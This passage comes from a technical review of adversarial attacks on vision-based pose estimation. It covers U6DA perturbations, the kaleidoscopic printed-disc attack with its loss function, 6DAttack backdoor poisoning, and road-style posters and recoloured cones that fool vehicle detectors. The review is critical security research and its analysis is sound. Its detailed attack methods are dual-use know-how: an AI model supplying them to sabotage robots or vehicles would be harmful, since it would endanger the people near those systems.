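An RGB-D camera records the colour and distance of each pixel. Zhang and colleagues gave three RGB-D models the attacked colour images from LINEMOD and left the depth measurements unchanged. Average ADD accuracy fell from 99.78% to 89.45% for FFB6D, from 99.32% to 93.05% for PVN3D and from 95.34% to 94.79% for DenseFusion.

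They conclude that the attack "only slightly affected" these models. That is fair for the averages, but a few objects account for most of the losses. PVN3D's accuracy on the driller dropped from 99.30% to 49.85%, three fifths of its total loss over the 13 objects. FFB6D fell from 98.76% to 51.71% on the ape, from 100% to 70.88% on the camera and from 100% to 74.21% on the hole puncher. A robot that handles only drills would fail on about half of the attacked images with PVN3D, but on fewer than one in ten with FFB6D.

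The driller was also the worst object for DenseFusion and among the worst for all three RGB models, while accuracy on the bench vise and the iron barely fell for any RGB-D model. U6DA computes its perturbation without using the victim model, so the models probably all received the same attacked images. If the perturbations for the driller were unusually strong, they would have harmed most of the models. Repeating the attack with a different surrogate would show whether the driller itself is easier to attack or this set of perturbations was unusually strong on it.

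DenseFusion's small loss calls for some caution because the model takes its object mask from a separate segmentation network, and Zhang and colleagues do not say whether that network also processed the attacked images. If the masks came from clean images, DenseFusion was not exposed to the kind of error that U6DA is designed to cause. Its accuracy even rose slightly on three objects. Random noise alone might account for losses this small, so a random-noise baseline would be more useful here than for the RGB models.

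Zhang and colleagues also designed the attack using a surrogate model that takes only colour as input. The experiment shows that depth helps against a colour-only attack, but it does not test an attack on both colour and depth. An attacker who can rewrite a robot's colour frames may be able to rewrite its depth frames too.

### The released images

Zhang and colleagues published the attacked test images as a dataset called U6DA-Linemod, so that others could test their own models and defences. The dataset has 13 folders, one per object. Under the instructions in the repository of Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), users back up the original LINEMOD test images in BOP benchmark format, then copy the attacked ones over them.

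Because the images are fixed, a good score on them shows resistance to one set of perturbations, not to an attacker who computes new ones for the model or defence being tested. Other researchers would have to reimplement the attack to make new perturbations, since the repository still listed the code as "coming soon" in November 2025. According to Ecosyste.ms, which indexes open-source projects, the repository last changed in May 2022 and had eight stars and no forks in January 2025.

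No later paper appears to report results on U6DA-Linemod. The repository's low numbers are consistent with this, but they are weak evidence because people can download the images without changing those numbers.

### Which models lead now

The RGB models that Zhang and colleagues attacked appeared at conferences between 2019 and 2021. Newer models work differently, and BOP, a benchmark that has run public competitions since 2017, is the best place to compare them. *BOP Challenge 2024 on Model-Based and Model-Free 6D Object Pose Estimation* (Nguyen, Tyree and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the sixth competition.

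Much of the competition now concerns unseen objects, which were not in the training data. In the standard version of this task, a method receives an object's 3D model and has up to five minutes on one graphics card to prepare. Its score is average recall (AR), the share of objects with a correct pose, averaged over several thresholds and three ways of measuring the error. AR differs from ADD accuracy, so these scores are not comparable with the LINEMOD figures. The table lists some of the 2024 results, averaged over seven datasets.

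| Method | Input | AR | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreeZeV2.1 | Colour and depth | 82.1 | 24.9 |
| Co-op | Colour and depth | 77.1 | 6.9 |
| FoundationPose | Colour and depth | 73.4 | 29.3 |
| Co-op | Colour only | 68.2 | 3.9 |
| FoundPose | Colour only | 59.6 | 20.5 |

Using depth raised Co-op's score by almost nine points. Nineteen of the 20 entries from 2024 that beat the best 2023 method used depth. The most accurate models are therefore not monocular, although monocular systems are cheaper and may be the only option without a depth sensor.

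The top scores have changed little since. BOP (2025) reports a best AR of 82.5 for unseen objects in 2024 and 86.0 for objects seen in training. In August 2026, the leading entry for unseen objects on LINEMOD Occlusion was still FRTPose-WAPR.v2, an RGB-D method submitted in September 2025. Its AR on BOP's leaderboard was 79.6, compared with 79.5 for an entry from December 2024. On T-LESS, a dataset of industrial parts, it took more than nine minutes per image, which is far too slow for live control.

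R6D (2026), the workshop that runs the competition, says the top methods for unseen objects have started to match those for seen ones. Its 2026 challenge instead tests how well models can find an object in 3D from a written description, and accepts entries until late November.

*Back to the Feature* (Rafiaei and Greenspan, 2026) presents B2TFPose, a colour-only method that needs no training on pose data. It matches patches of the photograph to patches of rendered views of the object, using features from DINOv3, a large public vision network. PnP with RANSAC turns the matches into a first pose, which later steps refine. When all three methods use the same detector and return a single pose estimate, B2TFPose reaches 56.4 AR, FoundPose 55.0 and Co-op 64.0.

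For objects seen in training, BOP lists PoseDETR, a colour-only model from January 2026, with 59.6 AR at 0.012 seconds per image. This is fast enough for live video, unlike most of the top-ranked methods.

Jungemeyer, Magaña and colleagues (2026), in *PIXIE*, use a 3D model without surface colour. They render maps of its depth and surface directions, match these to the photograph with a neural network, and compute the pose with PnP. They describe the method as inherently robust to changes in lighting and texture. This does not imply resistance to attack, because an attacker could still target the neural network that processes the photograph.

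### Whether anyone has attacked them

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published adversarial attack on FoundationPose, FreeZeV2, Co-op or FoundPose. The only other known attack on 6D object pose models is a backdoor that Guo and colleagues tested on PVNet and two other models in 2025. They call the security of these models "relatively underexplored". The lack of attacks on newer models is no evidence that they are robust, and the figures for GDR-Net, CDPN and PVNet could overstate or understate how far the newer models' accuracy would fall.

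FreeZeV2 has some features that should make a colour-only attack harder. As Caraffa, Boscaini and Poiesi (2025), in *Accurate and efficient zero-shot 6D pose estimation with frozen foundation models*, describe it, the method works like this:

1. One or more segmentation models propose masks for the object.
2. For points inside each mask, the system combines visual features from DINOv2, DINOv3's predecessor, with features that describe the local 3D shape.
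3. It matches these points to points on the 3D model, and RANSAC looks for a pose that fits the matches.
4. It refines the best pose against the depth measurements, scores the result for each mask and discards duplicates.

The depth sensor determines the positions of the observed points. An attacker who changes colours can affect which mask the system uses and which model point it pairs with each observed point, but cannot move the observed points. The shape features also don't depend on colour. If several segmentation models propose masks, one good mask may be enough to recover the right pose.

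U6DA's surrogate was trained on the same data as the victim models, so it would also have less in common with FreeZeV2, which uses networks trained on unrelated data.

Many of the newer systems use the same public networks. FreeZeV2 and FoundPose both use DINOv2, and so does CNOS, the detector used in many of the BOP entries. An attacker could therefore use DINOv2 as the surrogate, and one perturbation might disrupt both object detection and matching. Nguyen and colleagues identify 2D detection as the main bottleneck on clean images, which makes it an obvious target.

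The robot in *A Rapid Deployment Pipeline for Autonomous Humanoid Grasping Based on Foundation Models* (Yan, Liao and Ye, 2026) uses FoundationPose with an RGB-D camera, and it grasped a drink bottle at all five test positions. A separate detector must first find the bottle, and FoundationPose takes its initial depth values from the detected region. Even if depth makes FoundationPose itself hard to attack, an attack on the detector could make FoundationPose start from the wrong part of the scene.

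An easy first test of the newer models would be to run FoundationPose or FreeZeV2 on the U6DA-Linemod images with the original depth measurements, since LINEMOD is one of BOP's datasets. A high score would show only that these old perturbations do not transfer. A more demanding test would compute new perturbations on DINOv2 for the methods that use it, and attack the detector as well.

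## Attacks through the scene and through the training data

U6DA and the white-box attacks require write access to the camera's frames. An attacker without that access can put something in front of the camera or tamper with the model's training data.

### What a printed pattern has to survive

*A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) divides physical attacks into patches stuck on an object, textures that cover the object's surface, and optical attacks that use light or a laser. None of these gives the attacker control over individual pixels. At two metres, one pixel of the camera from the earlier examples covers 3.5 mm of an object, so printed details smaller than that blur together.

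An attacker who places a printed pattern in the scene can use any colour the printer can produce, so the budget ε no longer applies. However, the attacker can change only the printed surface, and anyone nearby can see it.

To keep a pattern working as the view and the lighting change, attackers usually rely on expectation over transformation (EOT), from *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017). The attacker maximises the average loss over many simulated photographs of the pattern:

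$$
\max_x\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[L(t(x))\big].
$$

Here x is the pattern, and t is a random combination of viewpoint, distance, lighting and noise. If the simulation is differentiable, the attacker can compute the gradient with respect to the pattern. EOT produced a 3D-printed turtle that an image classifier classified as a rifle from most angles. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), the simulation had to include colour errors because printers don't reproduce colours exactly.

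*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) found that adding simulated weather did not necessarily make patches more effective. The surface also matters. In attacks on robot control policies, *Tex3D* (2026) found that flat patches were more sensitive to viewpoint than textures on the object itself.

Making a network output a chosen wrong pose is harder than making it output a chosen wrong label. A target label such as "rifle" stays the same from every angle, but an object's true pose relative to the camera changes with the view. A pattern meant to make a mug always appear 5 cm to its left would have to shift the network's output in a different direction for each viewpoint. An attacker who only needs the pose to be wrong avoids this problem.

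### A disc that looks alike from all sides

*Kaleidoscopic Background Attack* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2025) targets a related task, working out where the camera was for each of several photographs of an object. Models for this task compare the photographs, and much of what they compare is the surface under the object. The attack replaces that surface with a printed disc.

The disc has 12 identical 30-degree slices, so turning it by 30 degrees leaves it unchanged. However far the camera moves around the disc, the pattern looks as if the camera had moved by 15 degrees at most. With five cameras evenly spaced around it, neighbouring cameras are 72 degrees apart, but the disc looks as if they were only 12 degrees apart. A model can still get the right answer from the object and the room, but the misleading disc fills much of each image.

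Repeating slices of an ordinary tabletop texture already causes some error. To strengthen the effect, Ding and colleagues optimised the slice against DUSt3R, a model that takes two images and outputs a pointmap for each, containing the 3D coordinates of every pixel. DUSt3R computes the camera poses from these pointmaps by an iterative alignment that is very hard to backpropagate through, so they defined their loss on the pointmaps. An attacker on PVNet can similarly compute the loss before the PnP solver.

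Both pointmaps use the first camera's coordinate system, so the cameras' relative rotation can be worked out from them. In the first camera's image, points on the disc are farther from that camera towards the top. If the second camera is a quarter of the way round the disc, the distance from the first camera increases from one side of the second camera's image to the other.

To measure this direction for coordinate i, the attack cuts the disc in half along a line l and subtracts the average coordinate in one half from that in the other. This gives δᵢ(l). It does the same for the perpendicular line l′ and combines the results:

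$$
\tau_i=\delta_i(l)\,u+\delta_i(l')\,u',
$$

where u and u′ are unit vectors at right angles to the two lines. The attack averages τᵢ over three pairs of lines, in case the object hides part of the disc, and then maximises the agreement between views a and b:

$$
L=\sum_{i=1}^{3}\frac{\bar\tau_i^{\,a}\cdot\bar\tau_i^{\,b}}{\lVert\bar\tau_i^{\,a}\rVert\,\lVert\bar\tau_i^{\,b}\rVert}.
$$

Each term reaches its maximum of 1 when the directions coincide. At the maximum total of 3, DUSt3R's output implies that both cameras face the same way. The loss mainly affects the angle around the disc. The supplement to *Kaleidoscopic Background Attack* explains that the loss has little effect on cameras that differ only in height angle or distance.

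The optimisation starts from random noise and takes about 20,000 signed gradient steps. Each step renders two views of the disc with a random object, room and lighting. Every 500 steps, the program replaces colours that a printer cannot reproduce with the nearest printable ones.

### Results with rendered and printed discs

In one digital test, Ding and colleagues rendered 1,000 sets of five views, using objects and surroundings not used in the optimisation. DUSt3R estimated the relative rotation to within 15 degrees for 97% of camera pairs with the tabletop texture, 46% with the same texture repeated in slices, and 22% with the optimised slices.

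Much of the effect comes from the repetition. Optimising the whole disc without dividing it into slices gave a share of 59%, so this disc did less damage than the repeated tabletop texture did without optimisation. A ceramic-tile texture repeated in slices, also unoptimised, reduced the share to 31%. The disc optimised without slices developed a rough six-fold symmetry by itself, which suggests that optimising this loss tends to produce symmetry.

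For the physical test, they printed discs with a radius of 15 or 20 cm, placed 24 objects on them one at a time, and photographed each from five sides, 20 to 50 cm away. They took five sets of photographs per object. The table gives the share of camera pairs with a rotation error below 15 degrees. Only DUSt3R was a white-box target, so the results for the other models measure how well the attack transfers.

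| Model | Tabletop texture | Repeated slices | Optimised slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUSt3R | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| MASt3R | 99% | 45% | 6% |
| Ray Diffusion | 79% | 29% | 6% |
| Ray Regression | 79% | 27% | 10% |
| RelPose++ | 57% | 30% | 20% |
| PoseDiffusion | 64% | 19% | 14% |

Physical attacks are usually weaker than their digital versions, but this one was stronger against DUSt3R when printed. The camera positions may explain part of the difference. The digital test placed cameras at random angles around the disc, so some pairs were close together, and predicting no movement between them was nearly correct. The physical test spaced the cameras evenly.

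For PoseDiffusion, repetition alone caused most of the damage, and optimisation lowered the share only from 19% to 14%. The optimised disc also did not make every model give the same orientation for all the cameras. On a similarity score where 1 means identical, all six models scored 0.62 with the tabletop texture. The optimised disc raised this to 0.94 for DUSt3R and 0.86 for MASt3R, but only to 0.65–0.69 for the other four, which mostly returned wrong orientations that differed from one another.

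Ding and colleagues also tried COLMAP, a classical program that matches points between photographs, with learned point matching. With only five views, its rotations were almost always wrong, even on the tabletop texture. It returned a pose for only 58.5% of the images with that texture, compared with more than 97% with either type of sliced disc. The discs therefore led COLMAP to return a wrong but valid-looking pose for many images where it would otherwise have returned none.

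### What carries over to a single image

A monocular object-pose model has no second view to compare, so the kaleidoscopic loss does not apply. The background also affects it less. In PVNet, only pixels assigned to the object vote, and CDPN and GDR-Net work on a crop around the object. A disc could still disturb the mask, the detector's box or the predictions near the object's edge, but Ding and colleagues did not test this.

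The camera-pose study reports that small patches had little effect, because the models rely more on the texture of each image region than on the scene as a whole. If that also holds for object-pose models, a pattern beside an object would barely change the predictions on the object. A closer equivalent of the study's attack would be a repeated pattern on the object, such as a label around a can that looks the same when the can is turned. The methods for keeping a printed pattern effective under changes in viewpoint, lighting and colour would apply directly.

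The result applies more directly to a robot that moves its camera around a table and uses such a model to track where the camera is. If the robot uses a wrong camera pose to convert object positions into its own coordinates, those positions will be wrong even when every single-image estimate is right.

Later attacks on multi-view systems have gone back to editing image files. *PatchPoison* (2026) reports that inserting a 12×12-pixel checkerboard into a set of photographs can corrupt the camera poses and spoil the 3D reconstruction. *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2026) trains a generator that adds coordinated noise to all the views given to VGGT, a newer model that estimates camera poses and depth in a single pass.

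### How 6DAttack plants a wrong pose

A backdoor makes the physical part of the attack much easier. The model learns to react to the trigger during training, so the attacker can use an ordinary object instead of an optimised pattern. Guo and colleagues used a computer-generated mouse and Rubik's cube as triggers, along with a real banana and a real toy from the pose datasets.

Guo and colleagues' attack, 6DAttack, changes the target object's pose label by a fixed offset in every training image that contains the trigger. They poisoned 5% to 20% of the training images this way. For a model that uses depth, they also added the trigger to the depth maps. They trained on 80% of the images of each LINEMOD object, so poisoning 5% means altering roughly 50 images per object.

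6DAttack uses a separate version for PVNet because PVNet learns to predict directions to keypoints instead of poses. This version moves the keypoints by fixed offsets and recomputes the directions. A white-box attack that stops before the solver uses the same kind of false target, but here PVNet learns the target during training.

Guo and colleagues acknowledge that simple offsets distort the projection. Unless the offsets match a rigid movement of the object, PnP can only find the closest pose.

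DenseFusion and PoseDiffusion output poses without a separate solver, so the attacker only has to change their pose labels. Guo and colleagues argue that the offset must stay the same in every poisoned image, because irregular changes would disrupt training instead of producing a particular error.

Of the three models, only PVNet estimates an object's pose from a single colour image. DenseFusion also uses depth, and PoseDiffusion (2023) estimates camera parameters from a set of images. Guo and colleagues tested PoseDiffusion on one category, apples. The strongest results therefore come from models that do not perform monocular object pose estimation.

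### Disruption and control

Guo and colleagues report an attack success rate of 100% in all 26 combinations of model, object, trigger and poisoned share. A triggered prediction counts as a success only if it fails both the ADD and 2D projection tests and has more than 5 cm of translation error and more than 5 degrees of rotation error. Models trained without poisoned images had a success rate of 0%, so the trigger's presence alone doesn't seem to explain the failures. This is a demanding definition of a wrong pose, but it doesn't measure whether the attacker got the pose they wanted. Guo and colleagues mention that some triggered images produced no valid pose and others an unpredictable one, but they give no numbers for either. The difference matters because a robot can stop when it receives no pose but may act on a wrong one.

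The table gives the share of predictions on images containing the trigger that passed the ADD test against the attacker's chosen pose, which measures the attacker's control over the predicted pose. It also gives ADD accuracy on clean images before and after poisoning.

| Model and object | Trigger | Poisoned share | Clean ADD accuracy | Matches attacker's pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseFusion, cracker box | Mouse | 15% | 100.00% → 99.86% | 97.70% |
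| DenseFusion, pitcher | Banana | 15% | 99.85% → 99.85% | 95.44% |
| PoseDiffusion, apple | Rubik's cube | 20% | 71.79% → 71.27% | 72.77% |
| PVNet, can | Mouse | 5% | 54.39% → 53.97% | 8.37% |
| PVNet, can | Mouse | 15% | 54.39% → 17.99% | 15.48% |
| PVNet, cat | Mouse | 5% | 38.13% → 30.12% | 3.67% |
| PVNet, cat | Toy | 10% | 38.13% → 54.03% | 36.13% |
| PVNet, cracker box | Rubik's cube | 20% | 53.92% → 42.11% | 37.50% |

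At 15% poisoning, the attacker had nearly complete control over DenseFusion's predicted poses. For PVNet, the match rate ranged from 3.67% to 37.50%, so most triggered poses were wrong but did not match the pose the attacker intended.

PVNet seems to have missed the attacker's pose mainly in depth. With 20% poisoning and the mouse as trigger, its estimate for the can was within 5 pixels of that pose in the image 67.37% of the time, but passed the ADD comparison only 18.01% of the time. An attacker who only wants a robot to reach towards the wrong part of a table may not need exact depth.

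PVNet's general inaccuracy also limited the attacker's control. PoseDiffusion matched the attacker's chosen pose about as often as it matched the true pose on clean images, and Guo and colleagues say that control depends on how well the underlying model performs. A better-trained PVNet might therefore reproduce the attacker's pose more accurately, so these low match rates are not evidence that keypoint models resist backdoors.

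Guo and colleagues rendered the triggers into recorded images and report no test with a real trigger in front of a camera, although they cite earlier work in which traffic cones triggered a backdoor in a lane-detection system. A common object is easy to place, but it can also appear by accident. If any banana in view shifts the estimated pose by more than 5 cm, the operator may notice the fault before the attacker uses it.

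### How much clean accuracy the backdoor costs

In the abstract of their paper, published at the AAAI conference in March 2026, Guo and colleagues claim a "negligible impact on benign data". This holds for PoseDiffusion but not for PVNet when a larger share of the training data is poisoned. On the can, PVNet's ADD accuracy on clean images fell from 54.39% to 41.84% at 10% poisoning and to 17.99% at 15%. A user who tested the 15% model on ordinary images would probably reject it.

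Guo and colleagues support the claim with PVNet's 2D projection score, which they say always dropped by less than 12 points. It dropped by 13.3 points in one case, for the cat when 5% of images contained the toy. More importantly, errors in depth hardly affect this score. For the can at 15% poisoning, it fell by less than 5 points, while ADD accuracy fell by 36 and the 5 cm, 5 degree score by 35.

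The drop in DenseFusion's performance also depends on the metric. At 20% poisoning, its ADD accuracy on the cracker box was still 97.56%, but its 5 cm, 5 degree score had fallen from 100% to 81.41% and its 2D projection score from 100% to 78.70%.

PVNet also performed poorly without poisoning. Guo and colleagues' unpoisoned models scored 54.39% for the can and 38.13% for the cat, compared with the 95.47% and 79.34% that Peng and colleagues reported. One likely reason is that Guo and colleagues shrank the images to 224×224 pixels, about a third of their original width. At this resolution, a one-pixel error in apparent size causes almost three times as much depth error as in the original images. Peng and colleagues also added 20,000 synthetic images per object, which Guo and colleagues do not mention doing.

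The results are also erratic. Clean accuracy on the can rose from 17.99% at 15% poisoning to 28.87% at 20%, and on the cat from 38.13% to 56.48% after the toy was added to 5% of the images. With about 240 test images per object, the choice of images accounts for only a few points. The rest probably comes from differences between training runs, and the table has only one result per setting. The 17.99% may therefore overstate the usual harm from poisoning, but the results are too unstable to show that the harm is negligible.

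At 5% poisoning, PVNet lost less than one point on the can and the cracker box. But the attacker's pose appeared in only 8.37% and 29.75% of triggered images, respectively, so an attacker who wants the model to pass inspection has to accept a trigger that works less often. A careful user could also check the training images by drawing each object's outline in its labelled pose. The offset is large enough that the outline would visibly miss the object in a poisoned image. The user can't make this check if the attacker publishes only the trained model.

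### Retraining on clean data

Guo and colleagues tested one defence, retraining a poisoned model on clean images. They used a LINEMOD model with 5% poisoning and varied the amount of clean data.

Retraining moved the triggered predictions away from the attacker's exact pose, but it did not restore the correct pose or lower the attack success rate. Guo and colleagues report that the remaining error was consistent but in a different direction. The defence therefore reduced the attacker's control, but the model was still unsafe to use when the trigger was in view.

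A likely reason is that the clean images did not contain the trigger, so training on them changed the model's response to it only as a side effect of other changes to the weights. Training on images that show the trigger with correct pose labels would address the problem more directly, but a defender usually doesn't know what the trigger is. Adding many unrelated objects to the clean images might help if some resemble the trigger, though Guo and colleagues did not try this.

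## What a wrong pose does to an autonomous vehicle

A driving system's detector estimates where each car or pedestrian is, how large it is and which way it faces. A tracker links these estimates from frame to frame to calculate each road user's speed. A predictor then extends each path a few seconds into the future, and a planner chooses how to steer and brake. A detection error, such as a wrong pose, can therefore lead to a wrong manoeuvre unless a later step compensates for it.

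Most road systems do not estimate a full 6D pose but output a 3D box with seven numbers: three for position, three for size and one for heading, the angle about the vertical axis. This is usually enough because cars hardly pitch or roll on a flat road. RoI-10D (Manhardt, Kehl and Gaidon, 2019) is an exception and estimates the full pose from one image.

Zhang and colleagues did not test U6DA on road scenes, so the evidence about vehicles comes from attacks on 3D box detectors. Many of these attacks make the detector miss an object or detect one that isn't there, which is a different failure from a wrong pose.

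### From pixels to metres on the road

The cameras behind KITTI, a widely used driving dataset, have a focal length of about 721 pixels. At that focal length, a car 1.5 m high and 30 m away is about 36 pixels tall in the image (721 × 1.5 / 30). If the detector infers distance from this height, a one-pixel error changes the estimated distance by about 0.8 m at 30 m and 3.3 m at 60 m. A sideways shift of 10 pixels changes the car's estimated position by only 0.4 m at 30 m. A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 0.85 m of space on each side, so a shift of about 20 pixels at 30 m would place it on the lane line.

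Unlike a robot with a 3D model of its drill, a driving system also has to estimate the object's size. If it estimates the car's height as 1.6 m instead of 1.5 m, the same 36 pixels imply a distance of 32 m. An attacker could therefore change the estimated distance by altering the size estimate, without moving the box in the image, although a detector may also use other cues, such as where the wheels touch the road.

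In a KITTI example from *ShrinkBox* (2025), shrinking a car's 2D box by 34% in area caused an error of almost 8 m in the estimated distance. If height and width shrank equally, the box lost 19% of its height, which would make the car seem 23% farther away. An 8 m error would then correspond to a car about 35 m away. The example comes from a preliminary study for a backdoor attack and assumes an invisible trigger, so it shows how sensitive distance estimates are to box size more than how well the attack works.

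Heading errors matter most for moving cars. A simple predictor that assumes constant speed v and heading θ expects the car to move sideways by

$$
\Delta y=v\,t\,\sin\theta
$$

in time t. At 15 m/s (54 km/h), a car covers 30 m in two seconds, so a heading error of 5 degrees puts its predicted position 2.6 m to the side. If the car is in the next lane, an error of just over 3 degrees is enough to predict a collision with a vehicle that will be level with it by then. For a parked car, the same error changes nothing in the predicted path. Many predictors also use the car's past positions, which makes them less dependent on the heading in any one frame.

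Position errors affect the estimated speed only if they change over time. If the estimated distance to a car is 0.8 m too long in one frame and 0.8 m too short half a second later, the car seems to be approaching more than 3 m/s faster than it is.

Automatic braking often relies on time to collision, the distance divided by the closing speed. If every estimated distance is 10% too long, a closing speed computed from those distances is also 10% too high, and the time to collision stays the same. Adding a fixed 10 m to every distance leaves the closing speed unchanged, so the time to collision is too long and the system brakes too late.

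### What the 2023 study of camera-based detectors found

Xie, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Camera-based 3D Object Detection*, compared detectors of three kinds on nuScenes, a dataset recorded with six cameras around a car:

- Monocular detectors (FCOS3D and PGD-Det) predict 3D boxes from each image separately.
- BEVDet and BEVDepth estimate a depth for each pixel and use it to place image features on a bird's-eye-view map, a shared map of the surroundings seen from above.
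- DETR3D, PETR and BEVFormer combine the cameras' features without estimating depth explicitly.

The main attacks were white-box. Some changed every pixel by up to ε = 5, less than a third of U6DA's limit, in as many as 50 steps. Others pasted a patch onto each object. Both kinds had one version that aimed for a wrong class and another that aimed for a wrong position, heading and velocity. The second is the closest match to an attack on pose.

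The table gives the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), which runs from 0 to 1 and combines detection accuracy with errors in position, size, heading and velocity. The attacked score is an average over these attacks at several strengths.

| Detector | Past frames | Clean NDS | Attacked NDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | No | 0.395 | 0.134 |
| PGD-Det | No | 0.409 | 0.144 |
| BEVDet (ResNet-50) | No | 0.377 | 0.107 |
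| BEVDepth (ResNet-50) | No | 0.406 | 0.149 |
| DETR3D | No | 0.422 | 0.176 |
| PETR (VoVNet) | No | 0.455 | 0.153 |
| BEVFormer-Base | Yes | 0.518 | 0.145 |
| BEVDepth4D (ResNet-50) | Yes | 0.484 | 0.214 |

Clean accuracy predicted robustness poorly. BEVFormer-Base had the best clean score but did worse under attack than DETR3D, whose clean score was almost 0.1 lower. Each detector's drop in score is only approximate, because Xie and colleagues measured clean scores on the full validation set and attacked scores on a much smaller subset.

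Better depth estimates seemed to make detectors more robust. BEVDet and BEVDepth differ only in how they estimate depth, and with a ResNet-50 feature extractor, BEVDepth scored 40% higher under attack. With the larger ResNet-101, the advantage shrank to 21%. Detectors that don't estimate depth explicitly varied in robustness. DETR3D did well, but the small version of PETR scored only 0.119.

Xie and colleagues also found bird's-eye-view detectors more robust to attacks on position. Under such pixel attacks, BEVDepth scored 0.169 and PGD-Det 0.111, though their clean scores were similar. The bird's-eye view may not explain the whole difference, because PGD-Det takes images with about eight times as many pixels, which gives an attacker far more values to change. When the attacks targeted the object's class instead, PGD-Det scored higher, at 0.170 against 0.144.

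Purely monocular detectors also did badly under attack on KITTI. In *AdvMono3D*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) designed an attack that targets the 2D box, the 3D box and the depth in turn. It cut the average precision of the monocular detector GUPNet on cars of moderate difficulty from 16.4% to 1.0%, while an ordinary iterative gradient attack cut it to 2.2%. Adversarial training recovered part of the lost precision.

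KITTI's test for cars requires the predicted and true boxes to overlap by 70%, so a 4 m car fails if its box is shifted about 0.7 m along its length. At 30 m, an error of one pixel in the car's height in the image produces a larger shift than that. As with ADD accuracy, a score near zero could mean either that the detector placed the cars a metre off or that it missed them completely.

### Posters and objects on the road

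Recent work has concentrated on attacks that place something on or beside the road, which need no access to the vehicle's video.

In *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) used posters that resemble the road surface to make detectors detect a vehicle where there was none. The 2 m by 4 m posters lay 7 to 10 m from the autonomous vehicle, almost directly ahead or behind. In the digital test, they rendered posters at two places in each of 1,000 nuScenes frames. An attempt succeeded if the detector detected an object within 2 m of the poster's centre.

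| Detector and feature extractor | Random pattern | Photo of a real vehicle | Road-style poster |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet, ResNet-50 | 8.0% | 30.4% | 62.6% |
| BEVDet, Swin-Tiny | 1.7% | 25.7% | 60.2% |
| BEVDet4D, ResNet-50 | 3.4% | 45.1% | 49.1% |
| BEVDet4D, Swin-Tiny | 1.4% | 23.4% | 39.1% |
| BEVFormer, ResNet-50 | 1.4% | 6.3% | 44.5% |
| BEVFormer, Swin-Tiny | 1.5% | 20.9% | 37.3% |

On one version of BEVDet4D, a flat photograph of a vehicle worked almost as well as the optimised poster, so part of the weakness is that these detectors classify pictures as real objects. The poster's main advantage on that version is that a person is less likely to notice it.

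In calculating the success rates, Wang, He and colleagues counted any detection with a confidence above 0.1, but a driving system may ignore the weakest of these. They also adapted each poster to the scene where they tested it. Without this step, the success rate against BEVDet with ResNet-50 fell from 62.6% to 23.4%.

The physical test used a poster printed on banner fabric and a detector trained for the test camera. The poster caused the detector to detect a false vehicle in 49.4% of 344 cases in sunlight, 28.3% of 276 in shade and 19.5% of 292 indoors. Wrinkles and partial covering mattered less than the light: the success rate was 40.2% with the poster wrinkled and 43.8% with it partly covered. The detector was not connected to a vehicle's brakes.

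Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AdvMTO*, tried the opposite, making a real obstacle disappear. They changed the colours of a traffic cone and inserted it digitally into nuScenes recordings. BEVFormer's average confidence in the cone fell from 0.79 to 0.10. About 85% of the attacks succeeded, meaning they pushed the confidence from at least 0.3 to below 0.3.

The effect depended strongly on the cone's distance and orientation. For a cone optimised over several viewing angles, BEVFormer's average confidence was 0.07 at 6.5 m, the distance used in the optimisation, but 0.60 at 10 m. A vehicle approaching from farther away would therefore probably detect the cone before the attack took effect. Turning the cone by 45 degrees also brought the confidence back above 0.5. Cui and colleagues leave tests with a manufactured cone and real sensors to future work.

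An adversarial object can also keep a vehicle from detecting other road users reliably. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes SABER, an attack that places such an object in the surroundings instead of on the target vehicle. The attack degraded several bird's-eye-view detectors across camera angles and over time, which suggests that these detectors rely heavily on context.

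An older attack comes closer to a pure distance error. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Physical Adversarial Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation via Shape-Varying Patches*, covered a ninth of a car's area with a patch. In one example, a depth network placed the unaltered car at 6.8 m on average, and the patch added 19 m to that estimate. Another patch reduced the estimate to 5.1 m. These networks estimate a distance for every pixel, not boxes, so a driving system would still have to turn the depth map into objects.

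### How trackers absorb or amplify an error

A detection in a single frame rarely determines what a vehicle does. Trackers commonly require several matching detections before they add a new object, and they keep tracking a known object for a while after the detector loses it. Wang, He and colleagues acknowledge that a driving system would probably dismiss an object that appears in only one or two frames.

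At 50 km/h, a vehicle crosses the poster's tested range, from 10 m to 7 m, in 0.2 seconds, or two frames at 10 frames per second. At 10 km/h, it takes about a second, long enough for a tracker to accept the false vehicle. The poster therefore looks most dangerous in slow traffic, unless it also works from farther away. On KITTI images, its success peaked between 9 and 10 m and fell at longer distances.

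Some detectors also take past frames as input. When Xie and colleagues attacked only the current frame, adding a clean earlier one raised BEVDepth's score from 0.149 to 0.214. Part of this gain reflects a better detector overall, since its score without an attack also rose, from 0.406 to 0.484.

A poster or a painted cone stays in view from frame to frame, so the past frames contain it too. Xie and colleagues warn that errors can build up as a result. With every frame under attack, BEVFormer-Base scored 0.145 with past frames and 0.159 without, but past frames raised the small version's score from 0.132 to 0.159. The error in BEVFormer's internal map rose from 0.11 in the first frame to 0.27 in the third, then stayed between 0.22 and 0.28.

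In tests by Cui and colleagues, seeing a normal cone in earlier frames gave BEVFormer little protection against an altered cone in the current one. 71% of these attacks succeeded, compared with 86% when the altered cone appeared in every frame.

Trackers can also amplify an error that changes steadily. Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, studied vehicles that share LiDAR data (laser distance measurements). The attacker is one of these vehicles and does not alter camera images, but the attack still produces pose errors, and the later processing steps are the same as in a camera-based system. The attacker shifts the apparent position of a nearby car by at most 0.5 m in any frame.

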